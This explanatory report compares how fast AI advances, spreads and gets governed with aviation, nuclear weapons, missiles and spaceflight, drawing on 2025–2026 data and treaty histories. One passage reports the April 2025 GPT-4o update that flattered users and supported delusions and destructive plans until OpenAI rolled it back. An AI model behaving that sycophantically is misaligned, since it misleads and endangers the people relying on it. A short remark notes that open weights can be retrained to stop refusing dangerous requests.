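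### Whether the trend broke in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's figures for pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki proposed that developers use this measure to inform shared safety standards.

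*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February, about seven times as fast.

A METR research note of 5 December found no such break at that time in two other measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own capability index, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The note suggests that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written-out reasoning. A company that improves this skill can raise its models' benchmark scores while their loss hardly changes.

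Anthropic's experience fits this explanation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and warned that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Techkoll reports that Kaplan observed large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increasing capabilities with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

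Even if OpenAI's break is real, AI may not have caused it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, so two years of ordinary human research reached its models at once, in about March 2026. This explanation is simple and matches the date of the break. If it is right, the fast improvement should fade once OpenAI has caught up, whereas a strong feedback loop should sustain the improvement or speed it up. Another year of data may help to decide between the two explanations.

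### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, extends the argument from AI research to all research. It estimates that the computing power needed to run AI models of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let AI research effort grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% a year for human research effort.

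This growth has little effect while AI does very little of the world's research. Suppose people supply 100 units of research effort and AI supplies one. A year later people supply 104 and AI 25, and after two years people supply 108 and AI 625. Total effort grows by about a quarter in the first year and nearly sixfold in the second. The paper concludes that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

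The paper illustrates the consequences with a hypothetical in which the events of the last hundred years happen ten times as fast, but people still think and negotiate at their usual speed. Scientists would discover fission about 200 days before the first atomic bomb test, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. The twelve years between the first bomb test and the founding of the IAEA would shrink to a little over fourteen months.

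Ideas become harder to find, so each advance takes more research than the last. This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because growth in human research effort would help to offset the difficulty even without AI. If human effort grew 4% a year, it would increase about 50-fold over the next century, and the century's total would be about 1,260 times today's annual effort. If AI effort began at today's human level and grew 25-fold a year, it would match that total in 2.6 years. Even if AI effort only doubled every year, it would do so in slightly less than ten years.

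That calculation treats research effort as the only input and assumes that effort packed into a few years is as useful as the same effort spread over a hundred. Many researchers working at once would duplicate each other's work or wait for the same results. The paper acknowledges that progress would be slower in fields that need expensive or slow experiments, such as drug development and particle physics, than in mathematics or computer science. If half the time in a field goes to trials that nobody can shorten or avoid, even unlimited thinking can at most double its pace.

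Computing power is another constraint, since training, experiments and AI systems doing research all compete for the same chips. According to the paper, the largest training runs could still grow about 10,000-fold before they reach limits on electricity and other inputs. Kwa estimates that computing power is currently growing threefold a year. By Greenblatt's formula, that growth makes research about 1.6 times as productive each year, even without help from AI. A slowdown in chip production would therefore hold back progress even if the AI systems doing research kept improving.

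METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year, but the company redacted the details. The finding makes the feedback loop more plausible, but it covers only AI research, where most experiments run on computers, so it is weak evidence that medicine or physics would speed up as much.

### Bombs, aircraft and their successors

Weapons and aircraft designers also used computers. One of the first problems scientists ran on ENIAC, an early American electronic computer, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb, and Boeing later designed its 777 on computers. Each bomb test provided data for the next design, and the fission bomb became a component of the hydrogen bomb. But a bomb could not do calculations for its successor, and a 707 could not help engineers design the 747. A better bomb or aircraft made its designers faster only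 through what they had learned by building it.

Computer chips are a closer precedent, because engineers have used computers for decades to design the chips for faster ones. Each generation was also harder to make, so the number of transistors on a chip grew at a fairly steady exponential rate for most of that time, much as in the second row of the table of invented models. A feedback loop can therefore run for a long time without a sharp rise in the growth rate. However, people still came up with most of the ideas in chip design, whereas AI companies are trying to automate that part of their research too.

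AI differs in kind from the older technologies because it does part of the work of developing its successor. Its measured acceleration is nevertheless smaller than one that occurred in nuclear weapons. METR estimates a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, while the doubling time of the largest nuclear yield fell from 17 months to three when designers found the two-stage hydrogen bomb. That burst ended within 18 months, once they had used the new idea. If AI is causing most of the acceleration at Anthropic, a fast year of progress could make the next one even faster.

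## How fast a new AI model reaches its users

Faster research changes little outside the laboratory until people can use the results. Bombs, missiles and airliners took a long time to produce after their designs were finished. TWA, one of the largest American airlines, began flying jets in March 1959 and retired its last propeller-driven Constellation eight years later, in April 1967. The US Air Force put its first Minuteman missiles on alert in October 1962 but did not have 1,000 of them until 1967. By contrast, customers could use the AI model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, the same day the Chinese company Moonshot announced it.

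### From finished training to first use

A trained model is a very large file of parameters, the numbers it learned during training. After testing the model, engineers copy the file to computers in data centres. When someone uses a hosted model, their phone or browser sends each request to a data centre and gets the answer back, so they never receive the file. Each additional user takes some computing time, but the company doesn't have to build anything for that person as long as it has enough chips.

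According to Kimi, Moonshot's product site, K3.1 Pro was available immediately on the website, in the company's apps for office work and coding, and through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes trying it that day with a short typed command that included the model's name. A software company can switch its product to a new model in much the same way, by changing a name in its code, and the product's users may not notice. A careful company first checks that the product still works.

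Developers also change a model without changing its name. Willison (2025) points out in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in ChatGPT had five major updates in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. For each update, OpenAI further trains a pretrained model, partly on examples of ideal responses, so it does not have to repeat the pretraining.

| Step | Hosted AI model | Bomb, missile or aircraft |
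|---|---|---|
| Making copies | Engineers copy a file to more computers | Workers build each one in a factory |
| Delivery | Users connect over the internet | Crews move each one to a base or an airline |
| Learning to use it | Users type or speak as before | Crews retrain for each new type |
| Improvement | The company replaces the model, often under the same name | Engineers modify each one, or the owner buys another |
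| Withdrawal | The company switches users back to an earlier version | The owner stops using each one |

### Months between releases

| Company | Earlier model | Later model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 13 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 2 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 5 months |
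| Moonshot | Kimi K2, July 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 12 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 3 months |

Companies choose their own version numbers, so these gaps are only a rough guide to the design cycle. Most of the shorter gaps are between a model and an upgrade of it. K3.1 Pro, for instance, is K3 with more training, so it is more like a new version of the Boeing 737 than an entirely new airliner.

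An AI company can move most of its customers to a new model within days. Nuclear weapons took far longer to replace, even when new designs arrived as often as new AI models do. The United States added a new type of nuclear weapon to its stockpile about every nine months from 1945 to 1991, but each type had to be built in a factory, and older weapons stayed in service beside it for years.

### More than a billion users

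OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had a million users after five days and, by the usual estimate, 100 million after two months, so the number doubled about every nine days. Growth has since slowed. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, and it passed a billion in July. In early November an OpenAI manager put the figure at 1.2 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). At the February to November growth rate, the number of users would double in about 20 months.

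OpenAI had planned to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, so it was about seven months late (Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*). ChatGPT's growth was still fast compared with earlier products, though the size of the gap with Facebook depends on when Facebook's start is dated. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* reports eight and a half. The first probably counts from 2006, when Facebook opened to everyone, and the second from 2004, when it opened to students. Facebook also counted monthly users, and a billion of those is easier to reach than a billion weekly users.

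These figures measure how quickly people adopted a new kind of product, so they understate how quickly a new model can spread now. ChatGPT took three years and eight months to reach a billion weekly users, but OpenAI can give its next model to those users without having to attract them again. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it made the model the default for everyone in ChatGPT, including free users. Airlines switching to jets also had existing passengers, pilots and routes, but they had to buy each new aircraft.

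### Recalling a hosted model

The same central control lets a company withdraw a model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released another update to GPT-4o, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the new version praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. On 29 April the company announced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had returned users to an earlier version.

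Britain also took four days to ground the Comet after its last crash. Comet passengers had to go back to propeller aircraft, while ChatGPT's users, about half a billion a week at the time, simply got the older model.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways. It later said that its automated evaluations had generally looked good, and that a small number of users who tried the new version in a controlled comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, researchers' term for excessive flattery. Asking users what they like is a poor way to detect flattery, because people tend to enjoy it. OpenAI has since added a test for sycophancy.

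Withdrawing a model quickly limits the damage from a fault only after somebody has noticed the fault. The model's flattery was easy to see, and users posted examples of it within hours, but a model that gave slightly worse medical advice to a few people might stay in service for months. OpenAI could not take back what the model had already told people, and no regulator had the power to make the company act as quickly as it did.

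Customers can also resist the withdrawal of a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to the older model, and after they complained, the company restored it for paying subscribers within days.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Moonshot could have withdrawn K3.1 Pro in the same way for twelve days after its release, until it published the model's weights (its trained parameters). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the files were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and that anyone could run them independently.

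K3's weights were a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and K3.1 Pro is probably about the same size. Copying a file that large takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. By contrast, when Stalin ordered Soviet engineers to copy the American B-29 bomber in 1945, they had three complete aircraft to take apart, but their first copy did not fly for almost two years. A country that steals a bomb or aircraft design still has to build the weapon, while a copied model is already the finished product.

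Moonshot can delete its own files, and Hugging Face can take down the page, but neither can delete the copies that other people have made. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute made the same point about the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, which OpenAI could not have rolled back if the model had been open. People who have a copy can also train it further, as The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* notes. They can therefore train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

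Any safeguard has to be in place before publication. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the published model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Restoring missing knowledge is harder for users than removing a refusal, but a user with enough computing power and suitable data could restore some of that knowledge.

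K3.1 Pro was also close to the best models available. Willison reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points at its release, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which had 58. No earlier model that was open-weight, or about to become so, had scored as well relative to the leading models. Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models later in November, but K3.1 Pro remained just as capable for anyone who wanted to misuse it.

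Authorities have some influence over who uses K3 because the model is so large. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies bought in 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding K3 takes 20 of them. Most people who use such a model will rent access from a hosting company, and a government can order a company on its territory to stop. Such an order would deter casual users more than a criminal group or a foreign state that can afford its own machines, and it would not affect smaller open models that run on a laptop.

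### The argument that useful adoption takes decades

How soon people can use a model is a separate question from how much they change with it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades, even if its methods improve quickly. They distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limits: the invention of methods such as large language models, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations.

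Narayanan's slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate these limits. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because machines would outperform them within five years. Radiology is now projected to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and he does not think the projected growth is due to radiologists still beating AI at some particular skill.

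The historical comparison is with the electrification of factories. Many owners first replaced their steam engine with one big electric motor, kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines, and saved little. The larger gains came roughly forty years after the first power stations opened, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. On this view, a company that gives its staff a chatbot is still at the first stage, and the larger gains would come from reorganizing its work.

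Narayanan also thinks that slow adoption will hold back the technology itself, because models have already learned most of what they can from the internet and further progress has to come from real use, as it did with self-driving cars. This part of the argument has held up less well, because since 2024 developers have made large gains through reinforcement learning without waiting for workplaces to change. It may still hold for work whose quality only people can judge, where agents have improved less.

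In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) conclude that governments need not worry as much about how fast capabilities grow. Benefits and harms, they argue, arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, which leaves many points at which to intervene. They think this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. They do not expect the effects to be mild or easy to predict, and they say the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers.

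### Access, frequent use and reorganised work

AI has reached users quickly. About one person in seven uses ChatGPT each week. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) estimates that AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that took the internet about five. At one selective American college, 80% of students had adopted AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) attributes this partly to students already having the devices they needed and being able to use the software free. Adoption is very uneven between countries, however. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than half of working-age adults use AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, compared with under 10% in many poorer countries.

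The best data on use at work comes from a quarterly American survey run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, gives its results for May 2026:

| Measure | May 2026 | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who use generative AI for their job | 45.2% | 40.7% in November 2025 |
| Share of all work hours in which people use it | 6.3% | 0.5% to 3.5% in August 2024 |
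| Work time that users say they save | 2.2% of all hours | Not available |

Nearly half of workers use AI, but for only about one in sixteen of all hours worked. They estimate that each hour of use saves them about 21 minutes, which averages to a little under an hour per 40-hour week across the whole workforce. People are not very good at judging how much time a tool has saved them, and they don't always spend the saved time on more work.

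Surveys give different figures for frequent use. Poleg notes that in the same series almost four in ten employed adults had used AI for work in the previous week. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* that only 28% of employees in another study said they use it at least weekly. The two studies used different samples and questions, and someone who used AI last week might not describe it as a weekly habit.

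Narayanan's slides include the earlier figure for work hours as evidence of slow adoption. The latest figure is almost twice the top of that earlier range. The doubling time was about two years measured from 3.5%, or about 13 months measured from the middle of the range. At those rates, AI would be used in half of all work hours after three more doublings, which would take three to six years. Growth will probably slow before then, since the workers who found AI most useful likely started first. But "decades" now looks too long for simple use.

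There is much less evidence that work has been reorganised. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports a Gallup survey in which frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, while most saw no change in collaboration or mental effort. They seem to be doing parts of the same job faster. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, when about 41% of workers were using it. The gap arises partly because a shop with five employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000 in the firm figure. It also suggests that many people use AI before their employer has any plan for it.

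Firms that do have a plan are using AI much more than they were. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations. The amount of text it produced grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, doubling every 3.2 months. At firms that already had it by June 2025, the amount grew almost fourfold. Newer models tend to write more, so useful work probably grew less than this. Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenAI, conclude that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their operations.

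*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the electric factory would also have looked disappointing after four years. Weak economic effects today are therefore compatible with either slow integration or an early stage of a large change. The review also gives the main argument for faster change, which is that a sufficiently capable AI could adapt itself to an organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay its own use. An electric motor could do none of these things. But someone would still need to give an AI agent access to company records and accept legal responsibility for its mistakes.

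AI companies may be the first large exception to the pattern of organisations reorganising slowly around new technology. Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct and review code that Claude writes, a change that took less than two years. Unlike hospitals, AI companies have staff who understand the tools, work that computers can check, and few outside rules to satisfy.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker when they extend it from benefits to risks. A hospital has to reorganise before AI makes it much more productive, and thousands of people have to agree to that. But a criminal who wants to break into the hospital's computers can use a capable model without anyone's agreement, so the relevant delay for that kind of harm is the few hours it takes to download the model.

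### Chips, data centres and electricity

Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running it takes chips and power for every word it produces, and the total depends on how people use it. K3 uses about 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word, and each parameter requires about two arithmetic operations. Suppose a billion people each received 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words) a day from such a model. If H100 chips ran at a tenth of their top speed, which is realistic for this kind of work, supplying everyone would take about 120,000 of them, roughly the number in one large data centre.

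An agent that works all day might produce a million tokens. Giving one to each of those billion people would take about 12 million H100s and 16 gigawatts of electricity, the output of 16 large nuclear reactors. Agents also read a lot of text and demand has peaks, which would raise these requirements, while newer chips would lower them by doing more work for the same power. On these assumptions, companies already have enough equipment to supply a chatbot to most of the world, but not enough to give everyone an agent.

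Companies have to build this equipment piece by piece, much as they built airliners. A few factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. A large data centre usually takes more than a year to build, and connecting it to the electricity grid can take several years. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened one with 100,000 chips in Memphis after about four months, by using an empty factory and its own gas turbines. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected them to use 945 by 2030. At that rate their electricity use would double about every five years, almost the same doubling time as for an airliner's seats multiplied by its speed between the DC-3 and the 707.

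Better software quickly eases these limits for any given level of ability. Forethought estimates that the computing power needed to run a model of a given quality falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, the 12 million chips needed would fall to 1.2 million after one year and 120,000 after two. The shortage is therefore worst for the newest models. A company can offer a new model worldwide in a day, but until it has more chips, it may have to charge high prices or limit how much each customer can use.

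## The time between a breakthrough and an international agreement

Governments reach international agreements far more slowly than AI companies release models. The first agreements on aircraft, nuclear energy, long-range missiles and spaceflight came between nine and 28 years after the breakthrough in each technology. In every case, more than half of that time passed after a government had made a serious proposal.

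The table counts a proposal as serious if a government formally put it to others. The figures in brackets are years since the breakthrough.

| Breakthrough | First serious proposal | First agreement | First working agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, December 1903 | Paris conference, 1910 (6) | Paris Convention, October 1919 (16) | International Commission for Air Navigation, 1922 (19); ICAO, April 1947 (43) |
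| Nuclear fission, December 1938 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 (7.5) | IAEA statute, October 1956 (18); Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 (30) | IAEA, July 1957 (19) |
| Long-range missiles, September 1944 | American proposal at the UN, January 1957 (12) | SALT I, May 1972 (28) | None; export-control group, April 1987 (43) |
| Spaceflight, October 1957 | The same American proposal, nearly nine months before the first satellite | Outer Space Treaty, January 1967 (9) | None; a UN committee has met since 1958 |

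In January 1957, before any intercontinental missile or satellite had flown, the United States proposed putting tests of both under international inspection. SALT I came 28 years after the V-2 but only 15 years after the first intercontinental missile flight in August 1957.

In 1987, seven governments formed the Missile Technology Control Regime and agreed to restrict exports of missiles that could carry 500 kg at least 300 km. Germany had used a missile with that capability, the V-2, in combat 43 years earlier. The regime is a political understanding with no treaty or inspectors.

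Space law came fastest. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that the Outer Space Treaty entered into force on 10 October 1967, less than nine months after its signing. This may be partly because the two superpowers gave up little. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, where neither had stationed any, but does not stop missiles from crossing space on the way to a target.

A signed treaty may also do little. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal inspection process. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme.

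### How the start date changes the lag

The IAEA took 19 years or less than four, depending on when one starts counting:

| Start | Years to the IAEA, July 1957 | Years to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission, December 1938 | 18.6 | 29.5 |
| First bomb test, July 1945 | 12.0 | 23.0 |
| First Soviet bomb test, August 1949 | 7.9 | 18.8 |
| Eisenhower's proposal, December 1953 | 3.6 | 14.6 |

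The longest count includes the six and a half years before anyone had an atomic bomb, most of which passed in wartime secrecy. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from a Singapore research school, argues that AI need not repeat this delay because people can discuss its dangers openly. The shortest count leaves out an earlier plan that failed, so it measures how long governments took to set up an agency once they were ready to consider one.

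The length of the lag also depends on which event marks its end. The IAEA opened in 1957, 12 years after the first bomb, but it had no working safeguards. It adopted its first safeguards rules in 1961, and these covered only small reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. Someone who cares about inspections could reasonably put the lag at 16 or 23 years instead of 12.

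### The Baruch Plan

Scientists called for international control of atomic weapons before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about such control, and they refused. RSIS dates the call for regulation to December 1945, when the physicist Alvin Weinberg spoke to a US Senate committee. By then the United States, Britain and Canada had asked for a UN commission on atomic energy, which the General Assembly created in January 1946.

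In March 1946 a group of American advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone would not work. A country could lawfully generate electricity with the same plants it would need to make bombs, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions. The advisers proposed an international authority that would run the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. Inspectors would then only have to look for mines and plants run by anyone else.

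Bernard Baruch, the US representative, presented a version of this plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. His version added that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban the weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months.

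The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and in 1948 the commission reported that it was deadlocked.

Baruch's demand about the veto gave Joseph Stalin an easy reason to refuse, and historians still disagree about whether milder terms would have succeeded. Even without that demand, the plan would have required Stalin to open Soviet territory and abandon his bomb project, while American scientists still knew how to build a bomb. The United States would not give up its monopoly on the bomb in return for a promise.

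The speed of weapons development does not explain the failure. Between August 1945 and April 1948, shortly before the commission gave up, the largest yield doubled about every 27 months, compared with an average of 11 months between 1945 and 1954. Slow technical change was not enough to produce an agreement in the period before April 1948, even though only one country had the bomb.

### How the IAEA came about

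On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a much more limited plan to the UN. Countries with nuclear material could keep their weapons but would contribute some of the material to an agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity.

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, describes Eisenhower's proposal as an effort to share civilian technology and prevent the spread of weapons. Röhrlich says Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks, draw public attention away from its military uses and shape the new world order.

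Commercial interest had grown as well. RSIS says the US government kept nuclear technology almost entirely for military use in the 1940s, then changed its policy when it realised the country would fall behind if it shut out private companies. The Soviet Union and Britain had their own bombs by 1953, so American secrecy was less useful than before. In 1954 Congress changed the law to allow more nuclear exports and private ownership of reactors.

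The Soviet government at first refused to discuss an International Atomic Energy Agency until nuclear weapons were banned. It also objected, correctly, that power reactors would produce plutonium that other countries could use in bombs. The United States began drafting a statute with its allies, and Soviet negotiators joined later. India led the opposition to strict safeguards, which would apply to countries that bought reactors but not to those that already had weapons. In October 1956, 81 countries approved the statute, and the agency opened nine months later.

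Between Eisenhower's speech and the opening of the IAEA, the hydrogen bomb went from an 82-ton device to a weapon that aircraft could deliver. This did not delay the negotiators, because the agency would have no authority over weapon design. Governments agreed on a weaker kind of nuclear control while weapons were changing quickly, after failing to agree on a stronger kind when they were changing slowly. Röhrlich observes that the nuclear rules that took effect were those states would accept, not the most foolproof ones. Technical uncertainty slowed the test ban negotiations far more, which depended on what seismometers could detect.

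### How ICAO came about

In 1899, before the aeroplane existed, governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years. When they met again in 1907, several had begun to see the military value of flight, and France, Germany and Russia did not renew the ban.

The French government called a conference on air navigation in 1910. It ended without a treaty because the delegates could not agree on whether a country had to treat foreign aircraft as it treated its own. The First World War resolved this disagreement, and the Paris Convention of 1919 gave each country full control of the air above its territory. The convention, which the United States never ratified, also set up a commission to write technical rules.

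Between the world wars, some people campaigned to put civil aviation under international control and to create an international air force, according to Chesterman's review of a history by Waqar Zaidi. The *Economist* called the case for internationalisation "overwhelming" in 1933. Enthusiasm peaked during the Second World War, but negotiators settled for a promise that countries would make their own forces available to the UN Security Council under special agreements, and no country has ever concluded one.

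The conference that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) opened in Chicago in November 1944 and lasted 37 days. In the main dispute, the United States, which had most of the world's transport aircraft, wanted airlines to compete freely, while Britain wanted an international authority to share out routes and flights. The delegates agreed on safety and technical rules but left most commercial rights for pairs of governments to negotiate.

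A provisional civil aviation agency opened in June 1945, six months after the Chicago conference ended. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) replaced it in April 1947, once 26 countries had ratified the Chicago Convention. The Soviet Union didn't join until 1970. Other countries could run international flights without it, whereas a nuclear weapons agreement that left it out would have been almost worthless.

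Airlines wanted to fly between countries as soon as the war ended, but could not do so safely without common rules. Commercial interest therefore helped governments agree on safety in five weeks, though it kept them from agreeing on routes. Missile manufacturers had no similar reason to want foreign inspectors.

### AI from three start dates

Three events are plausible starting points for modern AI. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT.

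| Start | Years to the first treaty, September 2024 | Years without an agency, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | 11.9 | 14.2 |
| Transformer, June 2017 | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

Governments have moved faster toward an international agreement on AI than they did on any of the older technologies, if the count starts with ChatGPT's release in 2022. Four years after the first atomic bomb test, the UN's atomic energy commission was deadlocked and no agreement existed. The pace on AI is roughly in line with the older cases if the count starts with AlexNet in 2012. The AI treaty is not yet in force.

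Proposals for international AI bodies came early, as they had for nuclear energy. Canada and France announced a plan for an international panel of AI experts in December 2018. Chesterman argued for an international AI agency in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, but by 2025 saw no interest among governments in anything as elaborate as the IAEA. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, UN members asked only for an office to coordinate the UN's existing work on AI.

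Chesterman also points to the role of companies in AI, a difficulty that nuclear negotiators did not have. By 2022, companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that a Stanford University project was tracking. The UN is poorly suited to involving companies directly in its work, and often strongly opposes doing so.

### Which AI agreements bind anyone

| Step | Date | Legal force |
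|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, Britain | November 2023 | None; a declaration |
| Seoul summit | May 2024 | None; voluntary promises by governments and companies |
| Council of Europe convention | Opened September 2024 | Will bind those that ratify it, once it enters into force |
| Paris summit | February 2025 | None; the United States and Britain did not sign the statement |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Created August 2025 | None; reports and discussion |
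| New Delhi summit | February 2026 | None; a declaration |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | No treaty |
| US-China understanding on military AI | November 2026 | No published text |

At Bletchley Park, more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged risks from misuse of advanced AI and from systems that do not do what their makers intend. In their declaration, they described many of these risks as "inherently international in nature", as Wasil and colleagues note. Later summits also covered economic benefits and access to AI.

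#### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its AI convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The convention aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. On that record, the convention was still not in force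 more than two years after it opened for signature.

That is slow compared with the Outer Space Treaty, which took less than nine months to enter into force, and the IAEA statute, which took nine. But it is not unusual for a treaty that requires changes to national practice. The Paris Convention on aviation took almost three years and the Chicago Convention more than two.

Once in force, the convention will apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party can choose how to deal with other companies, according to the text published by the Council of the EU. The EU says it will apply the convention's principles to companies through its AI law, and Norway has promised to apply them too. Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence.

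The United States signed the convention on the first day but has not ratified it, and China has not signed. The convention also largely exempts research on systems not yet available for use, so it would do little to control how companies develop frontier models even if every signatory ratified it.

#### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution creating a 40-member scientific panel to summarise evidence on AI without recommending particular policies. The resolution also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both cover only non-military AI, and neither can inspect a company or require a government to do anything. Their closest nuclear parallel is therefore the committee of experts that met in Geneva in 1958, not the IAEA.

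#### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later, during Donald Trump's visit to China, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) says the next round would take place in November.

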